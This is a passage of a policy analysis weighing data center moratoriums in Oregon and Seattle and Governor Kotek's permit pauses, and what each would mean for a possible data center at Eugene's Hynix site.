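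By mid-September, OPB had listed Salem among the cities with a temporary ban. The ban may not stop the project that prompted it, because the developers filed before it was adopted. If the council adopted the usual 120-day moratorium on August 3, it expired on December 1 unless councilors extended it.

To vote on August 3, Salem would have had to send the state its 45-day notice by June 19, more than a month before the public learned of the project. The city may have sent a notice early or used another procedure, so its quick vote doesn't show that Eugene could legally act within a week.

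Eugene is better placed than Salem was because attorney Bill Kloos's request became public in July, before anyone had applied to build, and because city employees can no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data centers. The council has known for months that a developer might be interested, so it will have less excuse than Salem's council if an application arrives before it acts.

Rogoway also cited Forest Grove, southwest of Hillsboro, as a city that acted too late. A startup built a data center there between a housing subdivision and a middle school, and councilors said an updated zoning code would have prevented it.

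### Woodburn and Hood River acted without an application

Woodburn's council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium on September 14, the same evening that residents filled Eugene's City Hall. Several Woodburn residents had asked for restrictions about a month earlier. Nobody had applied to build a data center in Woodburn. Verrus had looked at sites there but told OPB that it had no near-term plans in the city.

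Woodburn's main concern was water. City Manager Scott Derickson said that a single data center could need more than the city can provide, and that the city's water plan might not let it allocate that much. Eugene could not easily make the same argument, because EWEB could probably supply enough water for a data center at the Hynix plant.

Woodburn's moratorium runs until January 12, 2027, and the council can extend it by up to six months. Some residents want a permanent ban. Councilor Mark Wilk was not sure the city could adopt one but said it could write rules to decide whether a data center is compatible with Woodburn.

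Woodburn is evidence that an Oregon council will pause data centers in response to a company's early interest, but not that such a pause would survive an appeal. Kloos's client had a specific property under contract in July, so it might have more reason than Verrus to appeal.

Hood River had even less reason to expect a developer. A standard data center needs about 40 acres, according to Gorge Radio, and the city has no commercial or industrial parcel that large. Councilor Anna Cavalieri called the proposed pause "a solution looking for a problem" but voted to have staff draft it. The city was already updating its development code and expected to add rules for data centers.

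Walker reported in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* that the council first passed the resolution in April and renewed it in November. She described it as largely symbolic, which may explain why Bartholomew called Hillsboro's July moratorium the first in Oregon, even though Hood River acted three months earlier. Hood River's first pause also lasted more than eight months, longer than the 120 days Oregon law initially allows for a moratorium based on compelling need.

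Cavalieri's objection is weaker in Eugene, which has a 100-acre site beside the Hynix plant and has already received an inquiry. But a symbolic resolution would do little to protect Eugene if a developer filed an application. The council would need a moratorium that meets the state's requirements, or a change to the code.

### Seattle paused data centers and studied their power use together

Seattle's council acted after reports in April that four companies had asked Seattle City Light to serve five large data centers, which together could have used 369 megawatts. That averages about 74 megawatts each, close to the 84 megawatts once advertised at the Hynix site.

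Seattle's moratorium lasts a year and could run for another six months. It covers data centers with more than 20 megavolt-amperes of capacity (roughly 20 megawatts) that need an uninterruptible power supply. Councilmember Eddie Lin, its main sponsor, said smaller facilities process data for hospitals, universities and 911 call centers, and that the city could support them while preparing safeguards for large ones, according to the Seattle City Council.

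The council also passed a resolution directing city departments to study how data centers would affect the electricity grid, rates, water, land use, jobs and health. Seattle could cover these questions in one study because its council oversees both zoning and City Light. Eugene's City Council and EWEB's commissioners could agree on a joint study, but neither can order the other to take part.

Seattle could also act faster. Its emergency ordinance took effect immediately, and the city then had 60 days to hold a public hearing. Eugene could not use the same procedure because Oregon law requires the hearing first.

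### Which data centers would each size limit stop?

Hillsboro's limits mostly depend on the share of a site's electrical supply that servers use. Under the 20% threshold, an office with a one-megawatt supply could use up to 0.2 megawatts for servers, while a factory with 84 megawatts could use up to 16.8. This protects manufacturers that need their own server rooms but stops even small buildings used mainly as data centers.

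Seattle's limit depends only on electrical capacity, so small data centers can still open. New York's limit is higher. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul paused discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that could use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until the state completes an environmental study, which Hochul expected to take about a year.

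| Data center | Hillsboro's limits | Seattle's limit | New York's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, used only for servers | Paused | Not paused | Not paused |
| 42 MW, one unit of the Hynix substation | Paused | Paused | Not paused |
| 84 MW, both units | Paused | Paused | Paused |

A 50-megawatt limit would be a poor choice for Eugene because it might not cover a data center using one unit of the Hynix substation. A 20-megawatt limit would cover that data center and exempt local businesses with small ones, but it would fall short of the ban that Beyond Toxics wants.

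### How Kotek came to support a statewide moratorium

When Kotek canceled the Salem land sale on July 30, she was still waiting for advice from the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, which she had created in January. About a week later, she announced she supported local moratoriums until the committee reported and the legislature could consider new laws. The Oregon Governor's Office quoted her as saying local governments were "doing the right thing" by calling for a pause.

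Some Democratic lawmakers proposed a three-year moratorium on new large data centers across Oregon, which would last several times longer than any city's moratorium (Baumhardt, *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon*, August 4, 2026). Fifteen other states had proposed pauses in the previous year.

Kotek endorsed a statewide moratorium on September 8 at a rally of several hundred people outside the Capitol. KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) calls this a shift because she had previously avoided saying what statewide policy should be. She also paused data center requests involving state land. Willamette Week's *Kotek pauses all consideration of state land for data centers* (2026) reports that agencies had until September 14 to list any pending requests, including ones they were unsure about.

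The position of her Republican opponent, state Senator Christine Drazan, is less clear. Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported that on September 8 she also called for a statewide moratorium. A week later, OPB described her as supporting cities that adopt local bans, which would leave the decision to each city. By October, OPB was reporting that both candidates favored a moratorium.

### Would the state's permit pause stop a data center in Eugene?

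In October, Kotek told the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to stop issuing certain air and water permits to data centers through July 2027. The trade publication DCD called this a de facto moratorium in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. Unlike her September order, the pause can affect projects on private land.

A month earlier, Kotek had said the state lacked the authority to impose a statewide moratorium. Her office said the new pause was within DEQ's administrative authority because the agency can decline to issue its own permits without changing local zoning. A data center that needs none of those permits could still go ahead.

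Kotek's directive may not cover the air permit for a data center's diesel generators in Eugene, because the Lane Regional Air Protection Agency, not DEQ, issues industrial air permits in Lane County. A project that reused the Hynix plant and sent its wastewater to the city sewer might also need few state water permits. The Eugene council should ask both agencies which permits the directive covers before treating it as a substitute for local rules.

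### Objections from eastern Oregon and Washington County

The strongest opposition to the permit pause came from places that depend on data centers for revenue. On October 20, the Umatilla City Council declared an emergency over what it called "the threat of widespread financial loss", OPB reported. Councilors said the pause could cost the city millions of dollars in tax revenue. They hoped the declaration would persuade Kotek to reverse the pause, win support from other communities or help the city take legal action.

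But two of the three people who testified there had concerns about data centers. One of them, Mary Cahill, asked whether Umatilla had come to rely too heavily on the industry's money.

Umatilla's objection is reasonable for a city that has already planned around this revenue. Eugene has no comparable revenue to lose. It would give up possible future taxes, but it could still tax a manufacturer on the same land. The objection matters more to state lawmakers, who would have to decide whether one rule should apply to both cities.

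Officials in eastern Oregon also doubted that Kotek could slow the industry there. In September, Morrow County planner Tamra Mabbott told OPB she did not think any of the county's planned data centers involved state land. Amazon was going ahead with another project near Boardman.

Those predictions were sound for the state-land pause, but they came before the permit pause. DEQ had just opened public comment on an air permit for the Boardman project, so the October directive could delay the project if DEQ had not yet issued the permit. Data centers already operating would stay open, and companies could resume their plans when the pause ends. Growth there will probably continue unless lawmakers replace the pause with something longer.

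Jim Doherty, a Republican former commissioner in Morrow County, wants the state to restrict the industry. He spoke at Kotek's September rally and said data center regulation could unite rural and urban Oregon. He doubted that her state-land order would make any difference in his county.

Officials in western Oregon also disagreed. On September 1, Washington County's commissioners decided against a moratorium and drafted a resolution instead, according to *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now* (Megaw, 2026). The decision did not affect the moratorium that Hillsboro, a city in the county, had adopted itself.

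### Polling, Amazon's spending and the November election

Nearly two-thirds of likely Oregon voters favored a temporary ban on data centers in a poll commissioned by OPB. An earlier survey by the governor's advisory committee also found widespread opposition. About 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll that OPB cited.

Amazon increased its political spending and community pledges in Oregon as opposition grew, Sierra (2026) reported in *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor*. Dake reported that primary voters removed a long-serving state senator whom critics had portrayed as too friendly to data centers.

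Kotek won reelection in November, leading Drazan 53.2% to 43.8% with about 94% of the count reported, according to OPB's *Election results 2026* (2026). Kotek supports a statewide moratorium, but her win was not a clear vote on data centers because Drazan had also supported some kind of moratorium. Associated Press' *Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon* (2026) describes Kotek's campaign as focused on homelessness, mental health and education.

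Clackamas County Commissioner Diana Helm, who had proposed a moratorium there, won with 58% of the vote. Her win suggests that the proposal did not seriously hurt her, though voters may have supported her for other reasons.

### What would a statewide moratorium change for Eugene?

The legislature convenes in January 2027. Kotek plans to introduce a bill based on the advisory committee's recommendations, according to *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office. In its final report of December 2, the committee urged a 50% cut in tax breaks for data centers, Focal News reported. Kotek also wants lawmakers to pass a moratorium, and they already have the three-year proposal from August to consider.

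A statewide moratorium could do what Eugene would struggle to do alone. It could cover every zone in the city, as well as Springfield and rural Lane County, so developers could not simply move to a neighboring area. Because the legislature can write its own exception to the moratorium statute, Eugene would not have to prove a compelling need, and the pause could last three years instead of about ten months.

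The main drawback is a possible gap of about two months with no statewide restriction. Kotek's pause on state land ends on July 1, and her permit pause ends later that month. Under Oregon's constitution, a new law cannot take effect until 90 days after the session ends unless lawmakers declare an emergency. If the session ended in late June, the earliest effective date without an emergency declaration would be late September 2027.

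A local moratorium could cover that gap. If Eugene adopted one on January 28, the first 120 days would end on May 28, and a six-month extension would carry it into late November. The council would still need a better legal reason than waiting for the state.

State lawmakers could also limit Eugene's choices. A moratorium on "large" data centers might not cover one that Eugene considers too big, depending on the threshold, and it might exempt places that want the industry, such as Umatilla. Neither gap would harm Eugene if the law also let cities adopt stricter rules. But if lawmakers replaced local rules with one state standard, Eugene could lose the power to refuse a data center that met it.

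A three-year moratorium would also end. If Eugene had not amended its code by then, a developer could rely on the same list of uses that Kloos cited in July 2026, and the city would again depend on its September ruling.
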